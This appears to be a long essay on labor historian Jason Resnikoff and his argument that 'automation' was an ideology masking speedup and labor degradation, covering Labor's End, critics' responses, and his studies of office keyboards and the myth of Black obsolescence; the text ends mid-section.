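# Jason Resnikoff: Labor Historian of Automation and Technology

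## Training, union organizing and academic posts

Jason Resnikoff is an American historian of labor and technology who teaches at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. He studies how people have talked about machines and work, especially in the United States after the Second World War. His best-known work, *Labor's End*, is a history of the word "automation", which he treats more as a belief than as the name of a technology. This belief, which he calls the automation discourse, is that technological progress inevitably abolishes human labor, starting with manual factory labor. He argues that employers used it to draw attention to impressive machinery and away from harder work and weaker unions, and that a good part of the left believed it too. He has also written a prize-winning article on the office keyboard and, more recently, essays on artificial intelligence.

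### Columbia and Groningen

Resnikoff did nearly all of his training at Columbia University. He finished his BA at Columbia College in 2008, summa cum laude, with a prize for his senior thesis in history. His online CV, the University of Groningen's *J.Z. (Jason) Resnikoff, PhD*, also lists a Columbia MA (2014), MPhil (2015) and PhD in history (May 2019).

His dissertation was *The Misanthropic Sublime: Automation and the Meaning of Work in the Postwar United States*. In Resnikoff's account, older American liberalism tied a citizen's freedom to owning property that he worked for himself. After the war, many Americans saw work as merely a way to stay alive, so they looked for freedom outside it, and "automation" seemed to offer the way out. Resnikoff objects that if freedom means escape from work, and in the end from the limits of the human body, then nobody needs to fight over who holds power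 in the workplace. Meanwhile, managers sped up their workers, broke unions and moved jobs to places with cheaper non-union labor, and even some union officials called this progress.

Resnikoff draws his evidence for what happened to the work mainly from the car and computer industries, where he places the origin of the word "automation", and from the accounts of people who worked in them. He then traces the idea into the welfare programs of the Great Society, the New Left, Black liberation and second-wave feminism. He stops in the mid-1970s, when a militant rank-and-file movement and a growing distrust of industrial society pushed unions, managers and lawmakers to demand the "humanization" of work after decades of calling for its abolition.

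The thesis title adapts "the technological sublime", a term historians of technology use for the awe that Americans felt in front of great bridges, dams and factories. Resnikoff appears to add that admiring the machine came to mean despising the human body it was supposed to replace. A database of history dissertations lists the thesis as *Automatic America*, with the same year and adviser. That was probably a working title, since Columbia's repository and Resnikoff's CV both use the other one.

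Resnikoff's dissertation is as much about ideas as about factories, and his committee's mix of fields suited it. Casey Blake, a historian of American culture and ideas, sponsored the dissertation. The other members were Alice Kessler-Harris, who writes on women's work; Elizabeth Blackmar, a social historian of property and the city; Robert Amdur, a political theorist; and Nelson Lichtenstein, a labor historian and the biographer of Walter Reuther, who led the United Auto Workers (UAW) in the years when "automation" became a household word.

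In the fall of 2018, while finishing it, Resnikoff taught at Taconic Correctional Facility, a women's prison north of New York City, in a program run by Columbia's Justice-in-Education Initiative. His course was Contemporary Civilization, Columbia's long-running seminar on moral and political thought. He lectured in the university's history department from fall 2019 to spring 2022. Columbia University's *Jason Resnikoff* gives his title there as Core Lecturer, a post attached to the general courses that all the college's undergraduates take.

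Resnikoff moved to the University of Groningen in the fall of 2022 as assistant professor of contemporary history. The university still listed him in that post in July 2026, with the history of labor and technology first among his fields. The journalist Marta Checa also introduced him as teaching there when she interviewed him for the labor news site Equal Times in November 2025. A second site reprinted the interview as *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*.

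### A father in computing

Resnikoff wrote about other subjects before he turned to automation. In April 2013 he gave a conference paper on American psychologists in the First World War, and that year he also published essays in The Paris Review, including "The Indescribable Frankenstein". In the University of Illinois Press' *Q&A With Jason Resnikoff, Author of Labor's End*, he described how he moved from these subjects to the history of machines and work.

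Resnikoff's interest in automation began with his father, who worked as a computing specialist from 1966 to 2014. When newspapers and magazines took up automation again after the 2008 recession, his father would call him to discuss the coverage. Resnikoff looked for the origins of these discussions in the culture of the 1950s and 1960s, starting with Ray Bradbury's science fiction, which he already read every summer. He found automation mentioned everywhere, but he struggled to find out which machines had replaced which workers, and how. Writers used the word to mean a general force of history and treated particular machines only as examples of it. He thought many of them, including some who considered themselves critics, were taking their ideas from the publicity departments of technology companies.

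Resnikoff had written about his father once before, in *HAL, Mother, and Father* (2015), a Paris Review essay that considers his father's working life alongside two science-fiction films. In April 1968 his father was twenty-four and worked at Columbia's Computer Center, having previously worked for IBM in Poughkeepsie. He came out of *2001: A Space Odyssey* sure that he had seen the future. People around him expected so much free time that magazines worried about what the public would do with it. That free time had not arrived by 1979, when he saw *Alien*, which features a derelict spaceship and a crew that bickers over overtime. When a union organizer once visited one of the center's offices, few people besides his father showed much enthusiasm. His father came to regret their lack of interest in the early 2000s, when the staff faced a new round of speedups and union decertifications.

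Resnikoff drew on the same material for the essay and the dissertation but judged it differently. In the 2015 essay, he wrote that greedy people had betrayed his father's generous hopes. In the dissertation four years later, he saw the hope itself as part of the problem, because people who were waiting for machines to free them had stopped contesting how employers ran the workplace.

### Organizing on the medical campus

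Between those two positions, or overlapping with them, Resnikoff spent two years as the campus organizer for UAW Local 2110 at Columbia's medical campus, going from laboratory to laboratory to help researchers organize. The United Auto Workers has long organized outside the car industry, and Local 2110 already represented Columbia's clerical staff, who had won recognition in the 1980s.

*The Bad Ivy* (2018), his essay for the history site Tropics of Meta, gives the background. Graduate workers at Columbia had voted on a union in 2002, but the university appealed to the federal labor board and nobody counted the ballots. A second campaign went public in 2014 with two thousand signed cards. In August 2016 the board ruled that teaching and research assistants at private universities had the right to unionize. That December, 72 percent of those voting at Columbia chose the union. The administration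 still refused to bargain, and in April 2018 the graduate workers went on strike for a week. The medical campus mattered because many research assistants worked there. Resnikoff writes that the administration hoped to split them from the teaching assistants, and that its lawyers threatened an injunction the night before the union was due to picket there. The union moved its pickets back to the main campus.

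This account is partisan and ends with a prediction of victory, but the dispute it describes bears closely on his scholarship. Columbia's central argument was that graduate assistants were students and therefore not workers. Resnikoff answered that a professor who grades papers or runs an experiment is plainly working, and so is a graduate student who does the same thing. Columbia was denying that visible labor counted as labor, and he would later describe the automation discourse in much the same way.

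In the University of Illinois Press interview, Resnikoff says organizing taught him that people had made the conditions of a workplace, its equipment as much as its chain of command, and could change them. He then noticed that almost everything he read about automation, old or new, favored managers or at best consumers, so that readers learned to look at machinery as though they owned it.

It is hard to tell how much the organizing shaped Resnikoff's thesis and how much it confirmed one he already had, because he gives no dates for the two years and told the story after he had written the book. His conference papers provide some evidence. He was using the phrase "misanthropic sublime" by January 2016, months before the labor board's ruling, in a talk on James Boggs. Boggs, a Black auto worker and radical writer in Detroit, argued in the early 1960s that automation was making a growing number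 of people permanently unnecessary to production. That September Resnikoff gave a paper at Cornell on automation and radicalism. In November 2018 he spoke on Shulamith Firestone, who hoped in *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970) that machines would free women from childbearing and everyone from toil. A year later he spoke on Murray Bookchin, the anarchist who held that modern technology had made scarcity, and with it hierarchy, obsolete.

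All three were radicals who wanted an equal society and expected technology to supply a large part of it. Their views were harder for Resnikoff to explain than a car company's praise for its own machines. He wanted to know why people with every reason to distrust the company agreed with it about where the machines were heading. The other half of the argument was also appearing in his titles by the spring of 2019, when he called a paper for a labor history conference "Speed Up Will Set You Free".

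### Teachers and terms

His own answer to those radicals owes something to Blake. He accepts the usual Marxist remedy for alienating work, which is workers' control over how the work is done and with which machines, but he finds it incomplete. He says he took a sympathy for liberation theology from Blake, though he is not religious, and he draws on Martin Luther King Jr. and the Catholic monk Thomas Merton for the idea that a free life includes obligations to neighbors and strangers. "Liberation cannot be an escape pod built for one," he told his publisher. This partly explains why he is so unenthusiastic about visions of a life without work, which he suspects leave out other people as well.

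Resnikoff learned from Kessler-Harris, author of *Women Have Always Worked*, to look for labor that is everywhere and that nobody sees. She had shown this for women, and he applied it to the people around machines. He was surprised by how often an innovation that contemporaries called automation had left the amount of human work the same or increased it. He found that American businesses needed more clerks when they bought their first computers.

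An office of that kind can illustrate the terms he relies on. An insurance company might employ ten bookkeepers, each of whom keeps a set of accounts from start to finish, and then buy a computer. Bringing the machine into the work is mechanization, the same long process that put power looms into weaving. The company then breaks up the bookkeeper's job, so that some clerks only punch figures onto cards and others only sort the cards. This is deskilling, which lets the company hire people with less training for less money. A supervisor then raises the number of cards each clerk must finish in an hour, which is speedup and requires no new machine. The general worsening of the job, in skill, pace, pay, safety or independence, is labor degradation. Output per clerk has gone up, but nobody can tell from that figure alone how much of the gain came from the computer and how much from the quota.

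The thesis that this is how capitalism normally treats work goes back to *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, a coppersmith turned socialist publisher. Braverman argued that managers gain control by separating the planning of work from the doing of it. They move knowledge into the office, leave simple, cheap labor on the shop floor, and pick machines that widen the gap. Critics soon replied that he had described the process as too uniform. New machines create some skilled jobs and destroy others, and workers resist, sometimes successfully.

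Resnikoff's view is close to Braverman's. In *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, published in New Labor Forum, he calls the degradation of work typical of mechanization since the start of the industrial revolution. He describes employers breaking craft work into semi-skilled labor and hiding human labor behind an apparatus to get it more cheaply. He also denies that "automation" was materially different from earlier mechanization. He still has to explain why so many people, including some of the clerks, would say that the computer was now doing the insurance office's books, since Braverman's thesis does not answer that by itself.

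Barbara J. Fields, a historian of slavery and American racism, taught Resnikoff first as an undergraduate and again as a doctoral student. She did not sit on his committee, but he names her first among his influences and says he "basically lifted from her wholesale" his understanding of ideology. Fields describes an ideology as the everyday vocabulary people use to make rough sense of their social life, which lasts because that life keeps seeming to confirm it. She argues that race is such an ideology. It came to explain how a country that held liberty to be a natural right could hold people as slaves, and it made an arrangement of power look like a fact of nature. Resnikoff similarly argues that employers decided to speed up work or move it elsewhere, and that the word "automation" made their decisions look like something technology was doing on its own.

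Ideology in this sense is an error people have reasons to make, rather than a lie or a simple mistake. When the labor historian Rosemary Feurer interviewed Resnikoff for the Labor and Working-Class History Association's *Jason Resnikoff's essay on QWERTY & the Neuter Keyboard*, he said that some historians would label the puzzle "false consciousness" and leave it there. He thought the label pointed to something true but did not find it fully satisfying. The two ideas may be closer than he would like, since a clerk who credits the computer with work she is doing herself is mistaken, whatever a historian calls it. But a historian who calls her error ideology also has to show what in her office, and in her existing beliefs about progress, made it a sensible one. Resnikoff's account of automation depends on whether he can show this for each industry.

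## Automation as an ideology: the argument of Labor's End

Resnikoff published *Labor's End: How the Promise of Automation Degraded Work* in January 2022. It grew out of his dissertation and covers the years from the 1940s to the early 1970s. The chapters alternate between workplaces where employers said they were automating and arguments among politicians and intellectuals about what automation would do to society.

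His story starts with car companies after the war, when their workers belonged to strong unions. A federal law of 1935 required employers to bargain with any union their workers had chosen, but managers could still say that the jobs were about to disappear anyway. In *The Weakness of Labor, Not Automation, Is the Greatest Challenge Facing Workers*, a March 2023 essay in Jacobin, Resnikoff calls this "rhetorical cover for union busting". Managers described human labor as obsolete while people went on doing it under worse conditions. Workers could file a grievance against a foreman who sped up the line, but it was much harder to file one against a change that managers presented as progress, especially a few years after the atomic bomb and the first electronic computers, when Americans were ready to believe almost anything about machines.

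The idea then spread well beyond the people who had a use for it. Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers accepted it, as did Presidents Kennedy and Johnson and much of the student left. They disagreed about what should follow. Reuther and Willard Wirtz, Kennedy's labor secretary, wanted government retraining and a fair division of the gains, while the management consultant John Diebold expected the change to need little intervention. Few of them asked who should decide how people worked in the meantime, and in Resnikoff's account this is how the workplace stopped being a political issue.

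Resnikoff told Checa that from the 1950s union leaders were afraid of being called "anti-progress". They gave up both the fight for control of production, which he admits they could not have won, and the analysis that went with it. The admission makes it harder to say how much damage the automation discourse did. Congress had restricted strikes in 1947, and the big postwar contracts left most decisions about production to management in return for better pay and pensions. Union leaders who had already lost control of production had good reason to like a theory in which it no longer mattered. Resnikoff replies that if they had kept their own idea of economic growth, the free-market turn of later decades would have been much harder to sell. That may be right, but it is hard to test.

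Most accounts credit D. S. Harder, a vice president at Ford, with coining the word "automation", but they give different dates. Chris Tilly, a professor of urban planning at UCLA, gives 1946 in *The Robot Revolution That Never Came*, his review of the book for *Catalyst*. Others give 1947, when Harder set up an Automation Department at Ford. Resnikoff has elsewhere written both that car managers coined the word between the wars and that Harder coined it in the mid-1940s. The date has some bearing on the argument, because managers in 1946 faced a powerful union and might well have wanted such a word, but the United Auto Workers did not exist before 1935.

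### What the word referred to

Resnikoff argues that the word "automation" was vague, that the machines it described were ordinary mechanization, and that work grew harder instead of disappearing. Each claim could be true without the others, though they are easy to conflate, since people can use a vague word for remarkable machines and an ordinary machine can eliminate a job.

There is good evidence that the word "automation" was vague, at least once its use spread beyond Ford. Resnikoff found that Americans agreed automation was a revolution but could not agree what kind of technology it was. Diebold's book *Automation* (1952) made it a household word and extended it from factory equipment to computers that would "handle" information in offices. Ten years later, the researcher Donald Michael added "cybernation" in a pamphlet for the Fund for the Republic. As Elrod (2018) explains, Michael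 was combining automation with cybernetics, and people soon used the new word in much the same way as the old one. By then, either word could mean a machine tool, an office computer or the direction of history.

At Ford, though, "automation" began with a fairly definite meaning. Harder's engineers rearranged production so that parts moved automatically from one machine to the next, and workers no longer had to load and unload them. Timers, switches and relays controlled more of the process. This supports Resnikoff's second claim more than his first, because other industries had used most of these devices for years. Ford's innovation was to make them central to its manufacturing strategy.

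Ordinary mechanization could still have large effects. It had already displaced farm workers across much of the American countryside. Resnikoff can be right that automation was mechanization under another name, and a worker in 1955 could still have been right to fear for his job.

Resnikoff relies mostly on workers' own accounts to support the claim that work grew harder. In his 2021 Zócalo Public Square essay, *How ‘Automation’ Made America Work Harder*, he quotes a 1950s autoworker for whom automation had meant only "unemployment and overwork". Another called it a return to sweatshop conditions, with the man geared to the machine instead of the machine to the man. A company causes both unemployment and overwork when it lays off one worker and gives his tasks to another.

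Visitors to the plants could easily miss this. Resnikoff told Checa that someone walking into a Cleveland factory in the 1950s would have seen machinery apparently doing most of the work, though thousands of people were still in the building. The visitor could not see the jobs the company had already moved to the South, or that a man farther down the line was working harder for less pay.

Coal and meatpacking are less clear. Resnikoff writes in Zócalo Public Square that in these industries, as in autos, one employee now did the work of two, whereas offices that bought computers often had to hire more clerks. But a labor-saving machine is also supposed to let one employee do the work of two. If a miner with a better machine goes home no more tired than before, the machine has replaced his colleague. If the pace wears him out or he breathes more dust, Resnikoff's description fits. The ratio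 of workers to output doesn't distinguish these cases, which is why the testimony matters so much to him.

### The people who believed it

Resnikoff's evidence is different when he turns to intellectuals, because most of them wrote about automation at a distance. The sociologist Daniel Bell expected a salaried white-collar class to take the place of the industrial one. Herbert Marcuse, the German-born philosopher whom many student radicals read, imagined economic freedom as freedom from the economy itself, including the need to earn a living. James Boggs was an exception, since he worked in a car plant, but he believed in automation as firmly as they did. (Tilly's review has "Carl Boggs", a political scientist of that name, but his description of an African American socialist worker and intellectual fits James.)

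The feminists Betty Friedan and Shulamith Firestone both assumed, as Tilly points out in *Catalyst*, that technology could end the need for domestic labor, but they reached opposite conclusions about the home. In *The Feminine Mystique* (1963), Friedan argued that machines had taken over most of what once made housekeeping meaningful and had left wives with make-work. Firestone thought mechanization had not gone far enough. She wanted a revolution that would share out drudgery fairly and "eventually eliminate it altogether". On whether technology had made housework any lighter, Resnikoff cites the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found that household appliances often created new tasks.

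The most telling episode involves Students for a Democratic Society, the main organization of the New Left. Its leaders Todd Gitlin and Tom Hayden sent members to organize the masses of people they believed automation had thrown out of work. Gitlin later admitted that they had failed "to make a case for the quantitative impact of cybernation". The students had acted on the theory as few of its other believers did, but they could not show that its effects were as large as they had supposed. This is better evidence for Resnikoff than quotations from executives, since Gitlin and Hayden had reason to want the opposite result. It does not prove that machines had displaced no one, because unemployed people are scattered and few of them could have said whether they had lost their jobs to a machine, a recession or a factory in another state.

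### Lordstown

By the early 1970s, factory workers, whose jobs had been widely expected to disappear, were going on strike. The best-known dispute took place at the General Motors plant in Lordstown, Ohio, which built the Chevrolet Vega and was among the most modern car plants in the world. Robots did much of the welding, and the company had designed the line to produce about a hundred cars an hour, which gave each worker roughly thirty-six seconds per car. In late 1971 a new management team cut several hundred jobs and divided their tasks among the remaining workers. Workers let cars go by unfinished, filed thousands of grievances, and in March 1972 went on strike for about three weeks.

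Lordstown fits Resnikoff's argument very closely. The plant had robots, and the dispute was over how fast people had to work beside them. The settlement restored many of the lost jobs but did not give workers control over the speed of the line.

Lordstown became a symbol of wider discontent, which also led to strikes, sabotage and absenteeism at other plants. Officials and executives who had spent twenty years predicting the end of factory work now discussed how to make it bearable. They proposed larger and more varied tasks, teamwork, and more say for workers over small decisions. Resnikoff treats this "humanization" of work as a natural end to the story, because its advocates had conceded that factory work would remain. In 2019 he gave a conference paper on the subject. The University of Groningen lists it as "Where Have All the Robots Gone?", which is also the title of Harold Sheppard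 and Neal Herrick's 1972 book about dissatisfied workers.

Humanizing a job falls short of workers' control. A manager can enlarge a worker's task and later shrink it again, and the worker has no more right to object than before.

### Freedom from work, or freedom at work

Resnikoff told the University of Illinois Press that automation was an argument with two parts: that work and freedom oppose each other, and that the modern economy no longer needs human beings. He thinks both are false. The second is a factual claim, and the persistence of factory work is strong evidence against it. The first is a philosophical claim that would be worth debating even if every machine had worked as advertised.

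The problem predates industry. Thomas Jefferson, who wanted a republic of small farmers, feared that factories would create a class of dependent laborers. Marx wanted the laborers to take over the factories. The prophets of automation offered a way to avoid both the dependence and the takeover, since a society without factory workers would not have to decide how much power to give them. Tilly also traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that people fit to govern should leave toil to others. Machines would supposedly do that work instead, so that everyone could live as an aristocrat.

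Resnikoff objects that this treats a political arrangement as a fact about work. If a job is humiliating because the worker has no say, the remedy is to give the worker a say. His model is Martin Luther King Jr., who told striking sanitation workers in Memphis in 1968 that "all labor has dignity". Their work was often dangerous and very poorly paid, but King did not tell them to wait for machines to do it. Johnnie Tillmon, who led the National Welfare Rights Organization, similarly wanted the president to proclaim that women's work was real work, and wanted mothers to receive a living wage for raising children.

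Resnikoff argues here against the writers who call themselves "postwork". He had taken up the dispute before the book, in his 2018 article "The Problem with Postwork: Work and the Work Ethic as Units of Historical Analysis". The Nation's *Has Labor Become More or Less Powerful Over the Last Two Decades?* briefly states the kind of view he rejects. On this view, a job is a way to earn an income and not a source of worth, and nobody really wants to spend eight hours a day in a factory. If people owned the machines in common and had an income whether or not they worked, losing a job would simply mean more free time.

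Many people who think this way favor a universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, employed or not. Resnikoff discussed its history in Jacobin's *How Universal Basic Income Became the Pessimist's Utopia* (2023), a review of *Welfare for Markets* by Anton Jäger and Daniel Zamora. He opens with the proposal's unlikely mix of supporters, who range from the anarchist David Graeber to the free-market economist Milton Friedman and Mark Zuckerberg. Jäger and Zamora explain this mix by a shift in how both left and right saw the market and the welfare state. Part of the left had lost hope in socialism, and part of the right disliked democratic control of the economy, so both could accept cash payments. Resnikoff had given a similar account of automation, in which political enemies agreed because they had all stopped expecting anything from one particular kind of politics.

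Still, King and Tillmon are awkward to cite against basic income, because both also wanted a guaranteed income. Tilly supports one in Catalyst because people with something to fall back on can turn down the worst jobs and hold out for better ones, a reason Resnikoff should welcome. On that view, the payment gives workers more power over their work, even if it also lets some of them leave it. King and Tillmon did not, however, accept that the work itself was worthless.

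Some jobs would also remain unpleasant under workplace democracy, as Resnikoff concedes in his conversation with Checa. He gives the example of mining and says a machine might be better suited to some tasks. A postwork writer could reply that this is all they ever meant, and that people who controlled their own workplace might vote first to spend less time there. Resnikoff's argument is strong against anyone who would put off workplace democracy until the machines arrive, but weaker against someone who wants both democracy now and a shorter week.

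### Did the machines save labor?

Tilly admires the book, but he thinks Resnikoff goes too far in implying that managers bought new equipment mainly to disrupt old ways of working and hardly considered efficiency. Using government statistics, he calculated value added per manufacturing worker, adjusted for inflation. It more than doubled between 1947 and 1974, and more than doubled again by 1997. Some of the rise came from a change in what American factories made, with fewer clothes and more microchips, and some may have come from speedup. Tilly attributes most of it to better technology. He does not measure how much each factor contributed, but a more than fourfold increase is too large to explain by people working harder.

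Tilly gives two reasons why so many workplaces installed machines and kept as many workers as before, or hired more. First, new systems break down a lot until people learn to run them, so the savings come late. Second, a machine eliminates jobs when a company needs fewer people to make the same amount (the substitution effect), but it adds jobs when lower costs bring lower prices and customers buy more (the output effect).

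Suppose, for example, that a factory has 100 workers who each make 10 radios a week, or 1,000 in all. A new machine lets each worker make 20. If the factory still sells 1,000 radios, it needs only 50 workers, so the substitution effect is a loss of 50 jobs. But radios are now cheaper to make, so the company cuts its price and sells 2,600 a week, which takes 130 workers. The output effect has added 80 jobs, and the factory employs 30 more people than before. If sales had risen only to 1,500, it would have needed 75 workers. Because output per worker doubled, sales had to double to keep everyone employed.

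So a payroll can grow even when a machine saves labor. In the example, each radio takes half as much work as before, however many people the factory employs. Resnikoff's finding that companies with computers hired more clerks is strong evidence against predictions that clerical work would end, but it is weak evidence of how much labor a single insurance policy required.

But Tilly's figures, like the output of the insurance clerks with their quota, don't show how much of the increase came from the machine and how much from the speedup. Suppose the machine alone would have raised each radio worker's output from 10 to 15, and the company got another 5 by running the line faster. The figures would show only that output per worker doubled. Resnikoff complains in Jacobin that optimists and pessimists about automation both mistake every rise in productivity for labor saved. Someone would have to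 ask the workers or time the line to find out how much came from the speedup.

Telephones are a good test case because Tilly and Resnikoff both discuss them. Tilly points out that if every call still needed an operator, a huge share of the world's workforce would be working at switchboards. Writing in Zócalo Public Square, Resnikoff mentions automated answering services as a case where callers now do the operator's job themselves. He is right that some of the work moved to people who aren't paid for it. But pressing a few buttons is much less work than an operator used to do, and most of the labor disappeared.

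Resnikoff does not deny this outright. He writes in his conclusion that machinery "could reduce the amount of human labor necessary to produce goods", and he told Checa that machines do replace labor. Tilly complains that such remarks are hard to find among the many arguments to the contrary. In his review, the historian Andrew Russell warns readers not to expect data on which industries adopted which tools, or discussion of economists' struggles to measure productivity. He does not present this as a failing, since the book is about what people said and believed. But it limits what Resnikoff can establish. He can show that employers called a speedup "automation" and that workers suffered from it, but not what share of the postwar gain in output came from the speedup. Readers will want to know that share, because he claims in his subtitle that the promise of automation degraded work.

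### Benanav's explanation

Aaron Benanav, also a historian, agrees with Resnikoff that automation gets too much of the blame, but for a different reason. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he asks why there have been too few good jobs over the past fifty years. According to Mack Penner's review, *Aaron Benanav, Automation and the Future of Work* (2021), Benanav's answer is slow growth. Too many countries built factories to sell the same goods, world markets filled up, and manufacturing stopped expanding fast enough to employ the people who needed work. They took low-productivity service jobs instead, and most were underemployed, with too few hours or poor pay, rather than permanently out of work, as automation theorists had feared.

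Employment grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of output per worker. If a hypothetical country's factories raise output by 5 percent a year and output per worker by 3 percent, their employment grows by about 2 percent a year. If output growth then falls to 1 percent and productivity growth to 2 percent, they lose about 1 percent of their jobs a year. Technology is improving more slowly than before, yet it now looks as though machines are displacing workers. Penner calls the apparent surge in productivity a sort of statistical illusion.

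Benanav can therefore accept Tilly's figures. Factories do make more with fewer people, and he asks why demand did not keep up. Resnikoff is more interested in what happened to the workers who still had jobs. The two explanations are compatible, and a weak job market would make a speedup easier to impose, because workers who cannot find another job are less likely to refuse.

Benanav and Resnikoff also both want working people to control production. Benanav does not expect a basic income to achieve much while employers are strong and unions weak. They differ over what the control is for. Benanav wants people to share the necessary work fairly so that everyone has more free time, which is where he thinks freedom lies. Resnikoff wants people to be free during the necessary work as well.

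## Two case studies: the office keyboard and the myth of Black obsolescence

*Labor's End* covers many industries briefly, while two of Resnikoff's articles from the same period each focus on one group of workers. "The Paradox of Automation: QWERTY and the Neuter Keyboard", published in the journal *Labor* in December 2021, is about male managers who learned to type. The University of Groningen lists it as a winner of the journal's best article prize. "The Myth of Black Obsolescence", published in *International Labor and Working-Class History* in 2022, is about the much older claim that machines would leave Black Americans with no work.

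### Clerks and the first computers

In Zócalo Public Square, Resnikoff writes that the number of clerks at American companies grew from 4.5 million in 1947 to 9 million in 1956. Most were women, whom employers could pay less. Managers worried about the payroll and about unions, since a large room of clerks was starting to look like a factory floor. Consultants wrote reports for managers on "white-collar restiveness". Many companies bought computers, hoping to need fewer clerks.

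The computer cannot have caused the doubling, because few companies used one before the mid-1950s. The later figures are better evidence of its effect. Clerical employment kept growing until the 1980s, and one manager complained in the late 1950s that he had "just as many clerks and just as many key-punch operators as before". The computers of the time calculated quickly, but clerks had to type each figure on a key-punch machine, which made holes in a card. The computer then processed the cards in batches. Resnikoff writes that three in five people who worked with computers in the 1950s and 1960s held poorly paid clerical jobs. Paperwork was also growing, which may be an example of Tilly's output effect.

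Mary Roberge worked for a large Massachusetts insurance company that had twenty female clerks for every male manager. The clerks stamped, punched and filed cards all day, with no coffee breaks and strict limits on bathroom visits. Roberge earned $47.50 a week, which Resnikoff converts to less than $22,000 a year in 2021 money. IBM, meanwhile, said in a promotional film that "machines should work, people should think."

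### Why men started typing

Companies could have saved money on secretaries without computers by having managers type their own letters. Resnikoff told LAWCHA that employers tried for years to persuade them to do so, but male managers thought typing would endanger their masculinity. The writer Lynn Peril says executives carefully maintained their inability to type, much like their inability to make coffee.

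Secretaries did the typing and filing in a role people called the "office wife". Their bosses also expected them to make the coffee, fetch lunch, tidy up and put up with being treated as sex objects. In the late 1960s and 1970s, women office workers organized against this. They wanted unions, access to management jobs and an end to sexual harassment, and in Resnikoff's account they succeeded in abolishing the role.

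The office wife had also protected her boss from clerical work. Once she was gone, employers could give him her typing, so management jobs got worse just as women gained some access to them. One boss spoke of freeing managers from "the tyranny of the secretary". The desktop computer made the change acceptable to men, who would use a keyboard if it was attached to an impressive machine. Resnikoff calls the computer a Trojan horse and "really an afterthought". He thinks the women's movement was the real revolution.

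At least one manufacturer doubted that men would ever accept the ordinary keyboard. It offered them the Microwriter, a portable, bulbous device on which the user pressed several keys at once, as a pianist plays a chord. The developer claimed that the user wrote "into type" and wasn't typing. That denial suggests a worry about masculinity more strongly than the design does, since a manager might have wanted the device simply because it was portable.

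Resnikoff's other favorite image is a 1981 Caere Corporation advertisement for optical scanners. It shows a woman's hands and calls them "10 reasons why you're losing speed and accuracy in data entry". He was shocked to see a company say so openly that the human body was in the way. But the advertisement fits his older theme of contempt for the body better than it fits the story about managers, because a scanner that reads a printed number does save a clerk from keying it in.

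In some homes, children already associated the keyboard with men. In *Computers In The Workplace*, Thornburg (1984) told readers of the magazine *COMPUTE!* that his son, at seven, saw a woman typing in a Palo Alto office and said, "I thought only men typed." Thornburg himself wrote articles and books at a keyboard. One child in Silicon Valley is slight evidence, and the story was funny in 1984 only because most readers still thought of typing as women's work.

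The price of computers is an obvious rival explanation. In 1981, Xerox's Star workstation for managers and professionals cost more than $16,000 a desk, not counting printers and servers. Few companies would have bought one for every middle manager, even if the men had been willing to type. Cheap personal computers removed that obstacle later in the decade, so "afterthought" is too strong. But price can't be the whole explanation either, because typewriters had been affordable for decades and male managers still left them to women. It would be useful to compare a country where cheap computers arrived before women had organized in its offices.

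### The paradox of automation

The managers now did typing, filing and data entry that secretaries had once done for them. Resnikoff found that they called this "automation" and generally did not regard it as more work. The paradox in his title is that people whose employers had made them do more work came to believe that a machine was doing it.

Suppose a manager used to spend five minutes dictating a letter, and his secretary then spent fifteen minutes typing it. With a word processor, he types it himself in twelve. He now spends seven more minutes on each letter, so he is wrong to think the computer has relieved him. The company is still right that the letter takes less labor, since it pays for eight fewer minutes in total. Peril adds that word processing made it practical for one secretary to work for several executives. Resnikoff's paradox is therefore a finding about the managers and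 doesn't settle how much work the office as a whole required.

Calling the managers' mistake "false consciousness", a label Resnikoff finds unsatisfying, does not explain how they came to make it. The same men had recognized typing as work, and demeaning work, when a woman did it at a typewriter. Resnikoff argues that employers drew on the men's existing beliefs that some tasks were beneath a man and that advanced machines meant progress. He compares the computer to the automata of early modern Europe, mechanical figures built to astonish people. A manager at a desktop computer could feel that he was in charge of a powerful machine and taking part in progress. Peril notes that by the 1980s typing had a new name, "keyboarding".

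This is a better explanation than the label, but it requires evidence of what managers thought. Advertisements are good evidence of what manufacturers expected to appeal to managers, which may be different.

### Machines in place of slaves

For decades, the managers had enough status in the office to refuse to type. Black industrial workers had far less say over their jobs, and employers called their labor obsolete long before anyone used the word "automation".

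Resnikoff uses the term "myth of Black obsolescence" for the claim that industrial progress would have no place for Black workers because they were fit only for unthinking physical labor. The premise was false, since about half of the Black men working in New Orleans in the mid-nineteenth century practiced skilled trades. White craftsmen and lawmakers were meanwhile pushing Black workers out of such trades. Charleston, for instance, barred enslaved people from apprenticeships in them. Later writers who described Black labor as unskilled were partly describing the effects of these laws.

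Thomas Ewbank, a former US commissioner of patents, gave the myth its fullest early form. His pamphlet *Inorganic forces ordained to supersede human slavery* (1860), first read to the American Ethnological Society, predicted that machines and fossil fuels would end slavery. Ewbank did not think slavery had been wrong. He believed that civilization needed forced labor, that Black people were naturally suited to it, and that only machines could replace them. He thought that Black people would then need improvement to have any role in industrial society, and that the former slave might become "an overseer" of machines.

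Some opponents of slavery used similar language. A writer in the abolitionist newspaper *The Liberator* called for "the invention of machines to do slave labor". The poet John G. Whittier called slave labor "the labor of mere machines". They condemned slavery but accepted that the work itself took no thought.

After emancipation, reformers offered training. Samuel Chapman Armstrong, who founded the Hampton Institute to teach freedpeople industrial skills, considered Black workers "backward". Booker T. Washington set out to disprove this view at his Tuskegee Institute, but he too blamed the workers' position on their poverty and ignorance more than on employers who refused to hire them.

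Employers who did hire Black workers usually gave them the hottest and most dangerous jobs and claimed that they were physically suited to the work. Between 1918 and 1928, more than two-thirds of the Black workers at Ford's River Rouge complex were in the foundries. Employers brought machinery into some of these jobs. In 1930, the managers of a foundry in Birmingham, Alabama, rearranged a mostly Black department along an assembly line. Hosea Hudson, a molder there, said that production quadrupled but wages did not keep up.

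After the war, writers on automation again compared machines to slaves and offered everyone the benefits of having them. In 1957 the magazine *Mechanix Illustrated* promised that "by 1965 slavery will be back", with robots as the slaves. The futurist Robert Theobald suggested that Americans could be "the modern Greeks". Joseph Engelberger, who developed one of the first industrial robots, said it served a purpose now that "we can't have slaves or kick around black people anymore".

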